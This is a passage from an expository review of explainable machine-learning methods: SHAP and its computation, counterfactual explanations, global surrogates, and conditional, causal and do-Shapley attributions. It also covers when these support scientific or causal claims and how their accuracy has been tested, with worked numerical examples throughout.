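Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed that several popular measures for tree models violate this property. They compared two tiny models of disease risk. The first gives a score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. With equal numbers of patients in each of the four groups, the average score is 20. A patient with both symptoms scores 60 points above the average, and the Shapley value assigns 30 of those points to each symptom. An older method, which follows the tree's splits from top to bottom, assigns 20 to fever and 40 to cough.

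The second model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. The average is now 25 and the patient's score is 90. The Shapley value gives 30 to fever and 35 to cough, so cough's share has risen along with its effect. Under the older method, cough's share falls from 40 to 25, because the tree now splits on cough first. Two common global measures also rank cough below fever in the second model. One counts a feature's splits, and the other adds up the improvement from those splits. Permutation importance and the average size of the Shapley values both rank cough above fever.

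*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the axioms single out one answer only after the researcher has chosen v, and this choice can change the result. Chen and colleagues give an example in which absent features are set to zero. If a dataset codes men as 0 and women as 1, being male receives a share of zero in a man's prediction. Reversing the codes leaves the model's prediction for him unchanged, but being male now receives −10. Replacing absent features with values from real people avoids this problem, but the researcher must still choose whether to draw those values from everyone (the marginal version) or only from people similar to the person in question (the conditional version). The two versions can disagree when features are correlated.

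For an ordinary regression with no interactions, the marginal version is simple. Each feature's share is its coefficient multiplied by the distance between the person's value and the average:

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

If a model adds 3 to predicted income for each year of schooling, the coefficient for schooling is 3 for everyone. For a woman with 16 years of schooling in a population that averages 13, the Shapley value for schooling is 9, which is how far her schooling moves her prediction from the average.

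### Computing Shapley values for many features

The income example needed four expected values, one for each subset of its two features. Every additional feature doubles the number. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, thirty have more than a billion, and a hundred have about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to go through. Each subset also requires an average over many predictions.

One solution is to sample many orders of the features at random. For each order, the program switches the features one at a time from other people's values to the person's own and records how much the prediction changes at each step. It then averages the changes for each feature across the orders. This works for any model, but the results vary somewhat from run to run.

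Lundberg and Lee found a way to get more from each prediction. Their Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, to predictions for different subsets of features. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen LIME's weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular set of weights makes the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values:

weight of a subset of size s = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

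where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. In the income example, the two subsets with one feature each have a weight of one half. The regression has to start at 30 and reach 50, so if schooling gets a, experience must get 20 − a. The program chooses a to minimise the error on the other two values, 40 and 34:

(10 − a)² + (4 − (20 − a))² = (10 − a)² + (a − 16)²

The minimum is at a = 13, the value found earlier by averaging over the two orders. With many features, the program uses only a sample of the subsets and typically needs fewer predictions than the random-order method to reach the same precision.

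TreeSHAP, an algorithm developed by Lundberg, Erion and Lee, computes exact Shapley values for tree models without examining every subset of features separately. A tree with ten levels applies at most ten tests to any one person, so most subsets of a hundred features lead to the same leaves. The algorithm goes down each tree once, tracking the share of subsets of each size that would reach each branch. For M features and T trees with at most L leaves and D levels, this reduces the computing time from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to the order of T·L·D². With a hundred features and ten levels, the last factor drops from 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 100. TreeSHAP explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

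This speed made it practical to explain every case in a large dataset and combine the results. The most common summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of a feature's share, ignoring its sign. If schooling adds 13 to one person's predicted income and takes 9 from another's, its mean absolute value for the two is 11. Researchers often publish feature rankings based on this number, but Whitehouse and colleagues point out that no method existed for putting a confidence interval around it until their own work in 2026. An economist could report that schooling ranked above experience, but could not give the margin of error that referees would demand for a regression coefficient.

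### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's features that would produce a different prediction. An applicant rejected by a bank's model may care more about what would have changed the decision than about how much each feature contributed to it. For the income model, a counterfactual explanation might be "With two more years of schooling, your predicted income would be above 55."

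*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) treats the task as a search. The model's weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts the person's features instead, looking for an altered person x′ who minimises

λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a prediction that differs from the target y′, and the second penalises distance from the real person x. The program raises λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. To measure distance, it divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adds up the results. This measure favours explanations that change only one or two features, which are easier to understand.

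The method's developers tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the smallest change that would give an average predicted grade. A white student with an exam score of 18.3 would have needed a score of 34.9. A black student with a score of 28 would have needed a score of 33.5 and to be white. The second explanation shows that the model's prediction for that student depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it describes only one way to get a different prediction, and race may matter in another.

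The choice of distance strongly affects the answer. Before the developers adjusted for the different scales of the features, the program's answer for the student with 18.3 was to raise his or her earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so a huge change in grades counted as a short distance. There can also be several equally good answers, and offering a few may be more useful than giving only the closest.

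### Global surrogate models

To understand a whole black-box model, a researcher can try to build a simple copy of it, called a surrogate. She runs the black box on many cases, then trains an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, to reproduce its predictions. Efron's eight-group tree learned from which babies had died, but a surrogate tree would learn from the random forest's prediction for each baby, so it would describe the forest.

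Researchers can measure how closely the surrogate matches the black box by calculating R² against the black box's predictions instead of the true outcomes. If R² is 0.90, the surrogate fails to reproduce a tenth of the variation in those predictions, and that tenth may be concentrated in a small group of people. A high R² also does not show that the black box is accurate, since a surrogate can copy its mistakes.

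*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes a trade-off in simple approximations between how closely they match the model, how easy they are to understand and how many cases they cover. LIME covers fewer cases. A global surrogate has to cover every case, so it must match the model less closely or be harder to understand. If a small tree matched the black box almost perfectly, the researcher could use the tree for her predictions instead.

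Fisher and colleagues used a related approach to study COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They had its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, but not the program itself. Many different models could reproduce the scores about equally well, and each might rely on different features. So they computed the lowest and highest permutation importance that any sufficiently accurate model in a broad class could assign to race and sex. Unlike a single surrogate, this range shows how much a feature's measured importance depends on which model the researcher builds. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. The conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one accurate model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

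### What researchers have concluded from these methods

Apley analysed 1994 US census data on 30,162 people with an ensemble of 6,000 boosted trees. The model used twelve features, including age, education, occupation and weekly hours, to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. No one could have read the trees, but three ALE curves clearly summarised how the predictions varied with age, education and working hours. The predicted chance of a high income rose with age until about 50 and then declined. It rose at every level of education, with the largest jumps from an associate's degree to a bachelor's, from a bachelor's to a master's, and from a master's to a doctorate or professional degree. It also rose with working hours up to about 50 a week, most steeply between 30 and 50.

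A regression with a single coefficient for years of education would have missed the uneven steps. In the plot of age and hours together, moving from 35 to 80 hours a week raised the predicted log-odds of a high income by about 1.4 for a 25-year-old, which multiplies the odds by about four. For a 75-year-old the increase was about 0.6, which nearly doubles the odds. Apley suggested that 75-year-olds who work such long hours may do so because they need the money, but added that there could be other explanations. The plot shows what the model predicts for people of different ages but does not explain why the predictions differ.

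Partial dependence plots gave nearly the same curves for these data, but each took about nine minutes on a laptop, compared with nine seconds for ALE.

This was a demonstration of a new method, but social scientists more often use SHAP in their own studies to rank features. Liu and Yu summarise more than a dozen such studies. In one, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used boosted trees to predict crime levels in different areas and found that the most important features were the proportions of non-local residents and of people aged 25 to 44. In another, Ledesma and colleagues (2020) used a random forest to predict household wealth. The top features were the brightness of the area at night, the share of people using 4G phones and the share of public schools with drinking water.

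Such a ranking helps a government find poor districts without an expensive survey, because satellites can measure brightness at night. It would be a bad guide to policy, since installing street lights would not make the residents richer.

### The methods compared

| Method | Question answered | Local or global | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much worse are the predictions without the information in this feature? | Global | Shuffled cases are realistic enough for the model's errors on them to be meaningful |
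| Partial dependence | What does the model predict on average if everyone has this value? | Global | The model's predictions are sensible for every combination of this value with other people's features |
| Accumulated local effects | How does the prediction change, on average, as this feature rises in small steps? | Global | Each interval is narrow but contains enough people |
| LIME | Which features push this prediction up or down, close to this case? | Local | The model is nearly linear close to the case |
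| SHAP | How much does each feature contribute to the gap between this prediction and the average? | Local, but often averaged into a global ranking | The chosen way of filling in absent features suits the question |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would alter this prediction? | Local | The distance measure reflects which changes are small and possible |
| Global surrogate | What simple rule comes closest to the model as a whole? | Global | The simple model matches the black box closely in all the cases that matter |

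## From a description of the model to a claim about the world

An explanation method describes a fitted model, but a researcher usually wants to know about the process that generated the data. An economist who finds that schooling has the largest mean absolute SHAP value in her income model has learned something about the model. She can conclude that schooling raises incomes only if the explanation matches the model, the model matches the population, and the pattern in the population is causal.

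### Where the inference can fail

An explanation can approximate the model poorly, as when LIME fits a straight line to a sharp curve. Researchers can detect many such errors because they can run the model as often as they like.

Analysts have less control over whether the model matches the population. If it has overfitted, a faithful explanation will describe its mistakes. The records may also mislead. Deep Patient, for example, is a neural network that predicts diseases from patients' features. *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2020) reports that the philosopher Emily Sullivan accepted its predictions as reliable but argued that they might rest on spurious correlations, for instance because doctors test some kinds of patients more often than others. Held-out records from the same hospitals would contain the same correlations. Sullivan calls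 this lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty".

Zednik and Boelsen think SHAP can reduce link uncertainty, for example by showing whether diabetes predictions depend more on weight or on age. They add that it cannot show whether either relationship is causal. Even a model that reproduced every association in the population would not show the effect of changing a feature.

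### Choosing the quantity before the method

Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that much of the confusion comes from using one set of methods for two purposes. An auditor checks a model against known facts or legal standards, and may reasonably ask how it behaves on impossible inputs. A scientist wants to learn from the model, and so is interested only in behaviour that corresponds to something in the world. They recommend auditing and improving a model several times before drawing scientific conclusions from it.

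Their procedure for scientific inference starts with the estimand, the quantity to be estimated. In their example, a researcher called Laura has data on students in Portuguese schools and wants to know how mathematics grades relate to Portuguese grades, both out of 20. A regression on the Portuguese grade alone gives a coefficient of 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the available features reduces the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to the regression's coefficient.

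Laura's estimand is the average mathematics grade among students with a given Portuguese grade p. She next asks whether a perfect model could provide it. With squared error as the loss, the best possible model predicts the average outcome for people with the same features, m(x) = E[Y | X = x]. If Laura had that model, she could average its predictions over the students whose Portuguese grade is p:

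E[Y | P = p] = E[m(X) | P = p]

The choice of loss matters here because, with absolute error, the best possible model predicts the median, and averaging medians would not generally give the average grade.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a calculation of this kind a property descriptor. It gives the right answer when applied to the best possible model, and nearly the right answer for a model close to it. Laura's is a conditional version of the partial dependence plot. The ordinary version would set every student's Portuguese grade in the data to 5, including those who excel at everything else, while the conditional version averages only over the kinds of students who get a 5.

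Few students share any one grade, so Laura makes six more copies of the data, each with the Portuguese grade moved up or down by one, two or three points. She chooses that range because she believes grades are that noisy. A colleague who thought teachers graded more consistently would choose smaller shifts and might get a different curve.

The resulting curve has two sources of error. The trained model differs from the best possible one (model error), and Laura has only a limited number of students to average over (estimation error). An interval that covers both is

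estimate ± t × √(variance of the estimate across training sets and evaluation sets)

where t is the usual multiplier for the chosen level of confidence. Laura estimates the variance by resampling the data and retraining the network. Most of the uncertainty turns out to come from model error. The curve is fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but very uncertain outside that range, where there are few students.

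The interval is valid only if the training algorithm is unbiased, meaning that the models it would produce from many different samples average out to the best possible one. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a strong assumption that nobody can test, and it is doubtful for many machine-learning methods, which accept some bias to reduce variance. They add that resampling may underestimate the variance, so the true uncertainty could be larger than the plot shows.

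Laura could also have skipped the neural network and, for each Portuguese grade, averaged the actual mathematics grades of the students who received it. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to calculate the same quantity. A model is more useful when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is expensive to measure or lies in the future, because its predictions can fill gaps between the observed cases.

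### Marginal and conditional attributions

Marginal Shapley values fill in absent features from everyone, while conditional Shapley values fill them in only from similar people. The choice between them also depends on the question. Suppose a model is given schooling and a test score to predict income, but its prediction is just the schooling value. Both features are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For a woman with a value of 2 on both features, the model predicts 2, compared with an average prediction of 0.

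In the marginal version, the expected prediction is 2 once her schooling is known, whether or not her test score is known. If only her test score is known, the program fills in schooling from everyone in the data, and the expected prediction is 0. So schooling adds 2 in either order and the test score adds nothing:

schooling = (2 + 2) / 2 = 2

test score = (0 + 0) / 2 = 0

In the conditional version, the program fills in schooling from people with the same test score. Their average schooling is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the test score adds 1.8 if it comes first and schooling then adds only 0.2. If schooling comes first, it adds 2 and the test score adds nothing:

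schooling = (2 + 0.2) / 2 = 1.1

test score = (1.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.9

The marginal values show how the prediction changes when an input changes. Changing the test score has no effect, so its value is 0. The conditional values show how much each feature reveals about the prediction. Someone who knows only the woman's test score can guess that the model will predict a high income. If the two features were postcode and race, the marginal values would show that the model does not use race, and the conditional values would show that the model's predictions still differ by race.

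For learning about the population, the conditional version has the advantage of depending less on which model the researcher happened to fit. Two other models might use only the test score, or the average of the two features. Because the features are so closely correlated, all three models would make similar predictions for most people. For this woman, all three predict 2:

| Prediction equals | Marginal: schooling, test score | Conditional: schooling, test score |
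|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| Average of the two | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Test score | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 |

Like a partial dependence plot, the marginal version relies on unrealistic cases. Among people whose schooling is 2, the test score averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so a score below 0 is more than four standard deviations below average. Yet half the scores the program fills in are below 0. These cases matter only if the model uses test scores.

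Freiesleben and colleagues list eight questions that a scientist might use a model to answer. They match six to existing methods and found none for the other two. They conclude that scientific inference needs conditional versions of the common marginal methods. The conditional versions are harder to use, because estimating how the features depend on one another can be more difficult than the original prediction problem.

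Conditional Shapley values can also mislead. If income depends only on schooling, the test score still gets a value of 0.9, although it adds no information once schooling is known. A researcher who wants to know what the test score adds should use conditional permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions become without the score and is zero in this case.

Whitehouse and colleagues point out that the most widely used SHAP software computes the marginal version. A sociologist who runs it to study society therefore gets an answer to an auditor's question, which is about her model rather than about society.

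### Confidence intervals for SHAP

Whitehouse and colleagues move SHAP closer to the population in a different way. They keep the marginal version but replace the fitted model with the true regression, the average outcome for people with each combination of features. Their main estimand is the mean absolute SHAP value for that regression:

θ = E|φ(X)|

where φ(x) is the feature's Shapley value for a person with features x. Nobody knows the true regression, so the researcher has to estimate θ from data.

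The obvious approach, averaging the sizes of SHAP values calculated from a fitted model, carries the model's errors directly into the average. The usual confidence interval is then valid only if the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows, which is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the underlying regression. These cancel the largest part of the error, an idea also used in double machine learning.

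The absolute value causes a further problem, because its graph has a sharp corner at zero and the corrections need a smooth curve. They replace |φ| with |φ| × tanh(β|φ|), which is smooth at zero and almost equal to |φ| elsewhere. The number β grows with the sample, so the difference eventually becomes negligible. A 95 per cent interval then has the familiar form

estimate ± 1.96 × σ̂ / √n

where σ̂ is an estimate of the standard deviation.

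This result requires the outcome to be bounded and the error in the estimated SHAP values to shrink somewhat faster than n to the power −1/4. Not too many people may have SHAP values that are close to zero but not exactly zero. Finally, the mixed cases that marginal SHAP creates, which combine one person's schooling with another's test score, must not be too rare in the population. For two normally distributed features, this last condition holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5. The guarantee therefore does not cover the example above, where the correlation is 0.9, and social scientists often work with closely related features.

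If a feature is irrelevant to the outcome, its SHAP value is zero for everyone, so σ̂ shrinks towards zero and the usual argument for the interval no longer holds. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for σ̂, which makes some intervals wider than necessary but keeps them valid.

The intervals are guaranteed to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time only as the sample becomes very large. The simulation, which used five features, measured how accurate the estimated SHAP values were, not how often the intervals contained the true value. With the corrections, the mean squared error fell from 0.681 with 500 cases to 0.141 with 20,000. In a version without them, which also split the data between the two stages of estimation, it fell from 1.745 to 0.288. Part of the difference between the two versions comes from the splitting, although the corrections helped consistently.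 An economist with a few thousand cases therefore has a theoretical reason to use the intervals, but no measurement of how often they would contain the true value in a sample of that size.

### Why neither version gives a causal effect

A perfect model and a precise interval would still leave the causal question open. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a simulated test for diabetes. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

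G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and C averages 60 whether or not they have it.

Suppose a patient ate 100 at breakfast and has a reading of 130. From the reading alone, her chance of having diabetes is about 18 per cent. Her breakfast accounts for 40 points of the reading, and the remaining 90 is only 5 above the baseline of 85, whereas diabetes would have added 40. Given both values, her chance is less than 0.1 per cent.

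The conditional Shapley values divide this fall of 15 percentage points between the two features. Adding breakfast first changes nothing, and adding it after glucose lowers the chance by 18 points, so breakfast's share is the average, −9, and glucose's is −6. The marginal version, applied to the best possible model, gives breakfast about −23 and glucose about +8. Either version could lead a reader to think that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

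Breakfast gets a negative value because it is another possible explanation for a high glucose reading. In this example, glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population, but among patients with the same reading, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes. Statisticians call this collider bias. The model should use breakfast because it makes the predictions more accurate, but the association is not evidence of what breakfast does to the patient.

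In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe replaced breakfast with body mass index (BMI) and added a measure of average blood sugar. A high BMI went with a higher risk of diabetes, as it does in reality, yet its Shapley values suggested the opposite, because both blood measures were colliders. A doctor would notice the error because the link between obesity and diabetes is well known, but a researcher studying a newly discovered protein might miss a similar error.

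Freiesleben and colleagues note that one explanation method, the partial dependence plot, estimates a causal effect if the model predicts the average outcome correctly and the other features meet the backdoor criterion. For the effect of schooling on income, those features must account for every common cause of the two and must not include consequences of schooling, such as a person's current job. An economist has to justify this assumption with knowledge from outside the model. If she can, double machine learning is a more direct way to estimate the effect.

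### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Several newer methods build the outside knowledge into the attribution itself. The researcher supplies a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For do-Shapley values, the value of a set of features S is the expected outcome if someone set those features to the person's values:

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)]

The word "do" marks the difference between setting a feature and merely observing it.

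*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with salaries. Age affects education, and education affects seniority, which affects pay. Suppose a degree adds 4,000 to a salary directly and 3,000 through promotion to more senior jobs. Graduates are also four years older on average, and each year of age adds 500. If education is the first feature in the order, the marginal version puts the difference between a graduate and a non-graduate at 4,000, because it leaves seniority unchanged. The conditional version puts it at 9,000, because it adds the 3,000 from promotion and the 2,000 that graduates earn for being older. The do-Shapley version gives 7,000, the full effect of the degree, because it includes the 3,000 from promotion but not the 2,000 from age, which the degree does not cause.

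A do-Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the variables can be added. If education comes before seniority, the degree adds its total effect of 7,000, which includes the effect of promotion. If seniority comes first, the degree adds only its direct effect of 4,000. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so education is credited with 5,500, and the rest of the promotion effect goes to seniority. An economist who wants the total effect of a degree should therefore estimate it separately.

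Parafita and colleagues require a known causal graph and data that cover every combination of feature values. The effect of setting each group of features must also be identifiable, meaning the graph and data together determine it. Earlier methods might have required a separate formula and separate models for each of up to 2ᴹ groups of M features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal system and use it to simulate every intervention.

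*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) proves that researchers need to check identifiability only for each feature on its own. With ten features, that means ten checks instead of about a thousand. The paper also shows that many interventions are redundant. For example, if education affects pay only through seniority, changing education makes no difference to pay once seniority is set. Depending on the graph, an exact calculation for M features may need as few as M distinct values or as many as 2ᴹ.

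In the breakfast example, do-Shapley values are zero for both features, because neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes. This is correct, but a doctor still needs to know that glucose is a useful sign of the disease. Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values are meant for such cases. They treat the feature of interest as observed and the other features as set from outside:

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

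Setting a collider, unlike observing it, does not create a false association, so breakfast gets a share of zero and glucose keeps its share. But the shares no longer add up to the whole change in the prediction. An earlier method, causal Shapley values, also uses a graph but explains the model's prediction instead of the disease. It again gives breakfast a share, because changing the breakfast entry does change the prediction.

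For the patient who ate 100 and had a reading of 130, the versions give the following values in percentage points:

| Version | Breakfast | Glucose | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −23 | +8 | The effect of changing an input on the prediction |
| Conditional | −9 | −6 | What each value reveals about the outcome |
| Causal Shapley | −19 | +4 | The effect on the prediction, allowing features to affect one another |
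| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | The effect of each feature on the outcome |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −6 | What each value reveals, without collider bias |

These methods depend on the graph being correct. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that finding a valid graph is difficult and often requires expert knowledge, and they assume that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. Still, a graph gives referees something specific to dispute, such as whether age affects seniority directly.

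### Attributions for treatment effects

Some researchers estimate a treatment effect for each person and then apply SHAP to those estimates. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfoundingSHAP* that the result explains why the effect differs between people but does not identify the confounders, the variables that affect both treatment and outcome.

Suppose a cancer drug adds six months of survival for every patient. Without it, patients with early-stage cancer live 40 months and those with late-stage cancer live 30. Doctors give the drug mostly to patients with late-stage cancer, who make up 80 per cent of treated patients but only 20 per cent of untreated patients. Both groups then survive 38 months on average, and the drug appears useless. A researcher must account for the stage of the disease to find the six-month benefit. Yet SHAP values for the treatment effect assign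 zero importance to stage, because the benefit is the same at every stage.

Brockschmidt and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to the bias itself, the difference between the apparent effect of zero and the true effect of six months. Their method would attribute all six months of bias to disease stage. It assumes the researcher has measured every confounder, so it can rank the known ones but cannot detect a missing one.

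### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

A researcher without a defensible causal graph can still use an explanation to decide what to study next. Zednik and Boelsen imagine applying counterfactual explanations to Deep Patient and finding that the predicted risk of diabetes falls when a patient loses weight and has no sleep apnea. Medical researchers might then suspect that excess weight causes diabetes mainly in people with sleep apnea. Zednik and Boelsen call such inferences insecure because the model may be wrong about the disease, and they expect researchers to test the idea with further experiments.

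## Tests of whether explanations are accurate and useful

A researcher who takes a hypothesis from an explanation assumes that the explanation describes the model correctly and that she has understood it. Computer scientists have tested the first assumption with proofs and experiments on deliberately flawed models, and the second by comparing the decisions people make with and without explanations.

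### What SHAP values cannot reveal about a model

Suppose a model predicts income from schooling alone, and a woman with 14 years of schooling wants to know whether a fifteenth year would raise her predicted income. Because the model has only one feature, the efficiency property means her SHAP value equals her prediction minus the average prediction. The table gives three models' predictions, in thousands, for a population divided equally among five levels of schooling.

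| Model near 14 years | 8 years | 10 years | 13 years | 14 years | 15 years | Average | SHAP value at 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 20 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 40 | 10 |
| Flat | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Falling | 20 | 30 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 10 |

Her SHAP value is 10 in all three models, but another year of schooling would raise her prediction by 5 in the first, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it by 5 in the third. The positive value means that her prediction is above average, but it does not show whether more schooling would raise it.

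A SHAP value can also change when the model's predictions for a person and for people with similar schooling stay the same. For example, if the rising model predicted 50 for people with 8 or 10 years of schooling, its predictions for her and people with similar schooling would not change, but the average prediction would be 50 and her SHAP value would be 0.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. They consider a user who sees only the attribution for one case and must choose between two descriptions of the model near that case, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that the user correctly answers "rising". Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, that the user correctly answers "falling". The theorem states that

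specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin instead of reading the attribution scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing. The proof generalises the table by showing that, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both, because changing the predictions far from the case changes the average. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same attribution, and a user who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart.

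The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. One is efficiency, which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness. The other is a form of linearity, which requires that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the slope of the model's output along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

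The theorem also requires a rich class of models, in which a model's behaviour near one case puts few limits on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement, while linear regressions do not because their slope is the same everywhere. The predictions of random forests and boosted trees change in steps, so these models do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but a small decision tree could reproduce any row of the table.

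This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP misleads about any particular model. An economist who knew that her model's predictions always rose with schooling could rule out the other two rows. To see how often the problem arises, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple one-feature curves with a randomly chosen coefficient. The sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction for a quarter to a half of the curves.

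They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images. For a sample of cases, they moved one feature up and down by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how the prediction changed. They compared the results with what a user would infer from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both on whether raising a feature would raise the prediction and on whether the prediction was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the slope at the case itself, sometimes did much better on the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing.

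Researchers do draw such conclusions from SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. The theorem means the Shapley values were not enough to support this conclusion, although it may still be correct.

Their remedy is to ask the model directly. The woman in the example needs only two predictions, one for 14 years of schooling and one for 15. To check whether a feature matters anywhere within a range, a researcher can try random values from the range and see whether the prediction ever changes by more than some threshold ε. If the prediction cannot change faster than a known rate L, the chance of detecting a real change with n tries is at least

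1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each try has a chance of at least 40 per cent, so five tries detect the change at least 92 per cent of the time. The cost grows quickly if several features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 predictions for a detection rate of 90 per cent. A computer can make that many predictions quickly with most models of survey data, though it could be expensive with a large language model.

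### Sanity checks and planted shortcuts

Explanations are harder to test than predictions because nobody has a list of correct explanations to compare them with. One solution is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps, which shade each part of an image according to its supposed influence on the prediction. They first took trained networks and replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer after another. This erases what the networks had learned, so a map that describes what a network learned should change. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. A map that depends on the relationship between images and labels should differ between this network and one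 trained on the true labels.

Maps made from simple gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the weights became random, and still highlighted plausible parts of the image when the network had learned from random labels. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model or training data. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible. A person could easily have taken that map for a good explanation, even though the network no longer worked.

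*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation and simple gradients both passed a modified version in which each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. When an image has a single object in the middle, a method may shade it similarly for a good network and a useless one, so failing the original test does not prove that the method ignores the model.

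An economist can run the same kind of check on a table of data by shuffling the incomes, retraining the model and recalculating the SHAP values. If schooling still ranks first by a similar margin, the original ranking is poor evidence of a link between schooling and income.

A more demanding test is to plant a flaw and see whether the explanation exposes it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which were used to predict bone age, they added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. A network trained on these images can rely on the tag instead of the bones. The researchers also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background.

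The researchers confirmed that the networks relied on the tag by adding it to new images that the networks had placed in another group. They counted a network as flawed if more than 85 per cent of its predictions switched to "pre-puberty", and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent switched for each of the three signals.

When the researchers knew about the tag or the stripes and examined images that contained them, feature attributions could reveal the shortcut. The attributions worked less well for the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight. They also raised false alarms by highlighting planted signals that the network did not rely on. For ordinary images without the signal, the explanations of flawed and sound networks were too similar to give a clear warning to a researcher who did not already suspect a shortcut.

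Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three planted signals (a small square in the corner, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained another model to tell from an explanation alone whether the network was flawed, and tested it on networks it had not seen. Guessing would be right half the time. With saliency maps, the model was right 80 per cent of the time for the square, 83 per cent for the stripe and 72 per cent for the noise. With lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction, it was right 89, 88 and 80 per cent of the time.

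This method would be hard to use in a real study because Cardozo and colleagues needed many networks they already knew had the flaw to train the detector, and a researcher looking for an unknown shortcut has none. Their results still suggest that the trouble lies at least partly in how explanations present information to people.

### Disagreement and instability

Two explanation methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied this "disagreement problem" in 2022. In geophysics, *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) notes that LIME and SHAP can rank the same features in completely different orders, and attributes this to different definitions of importance.

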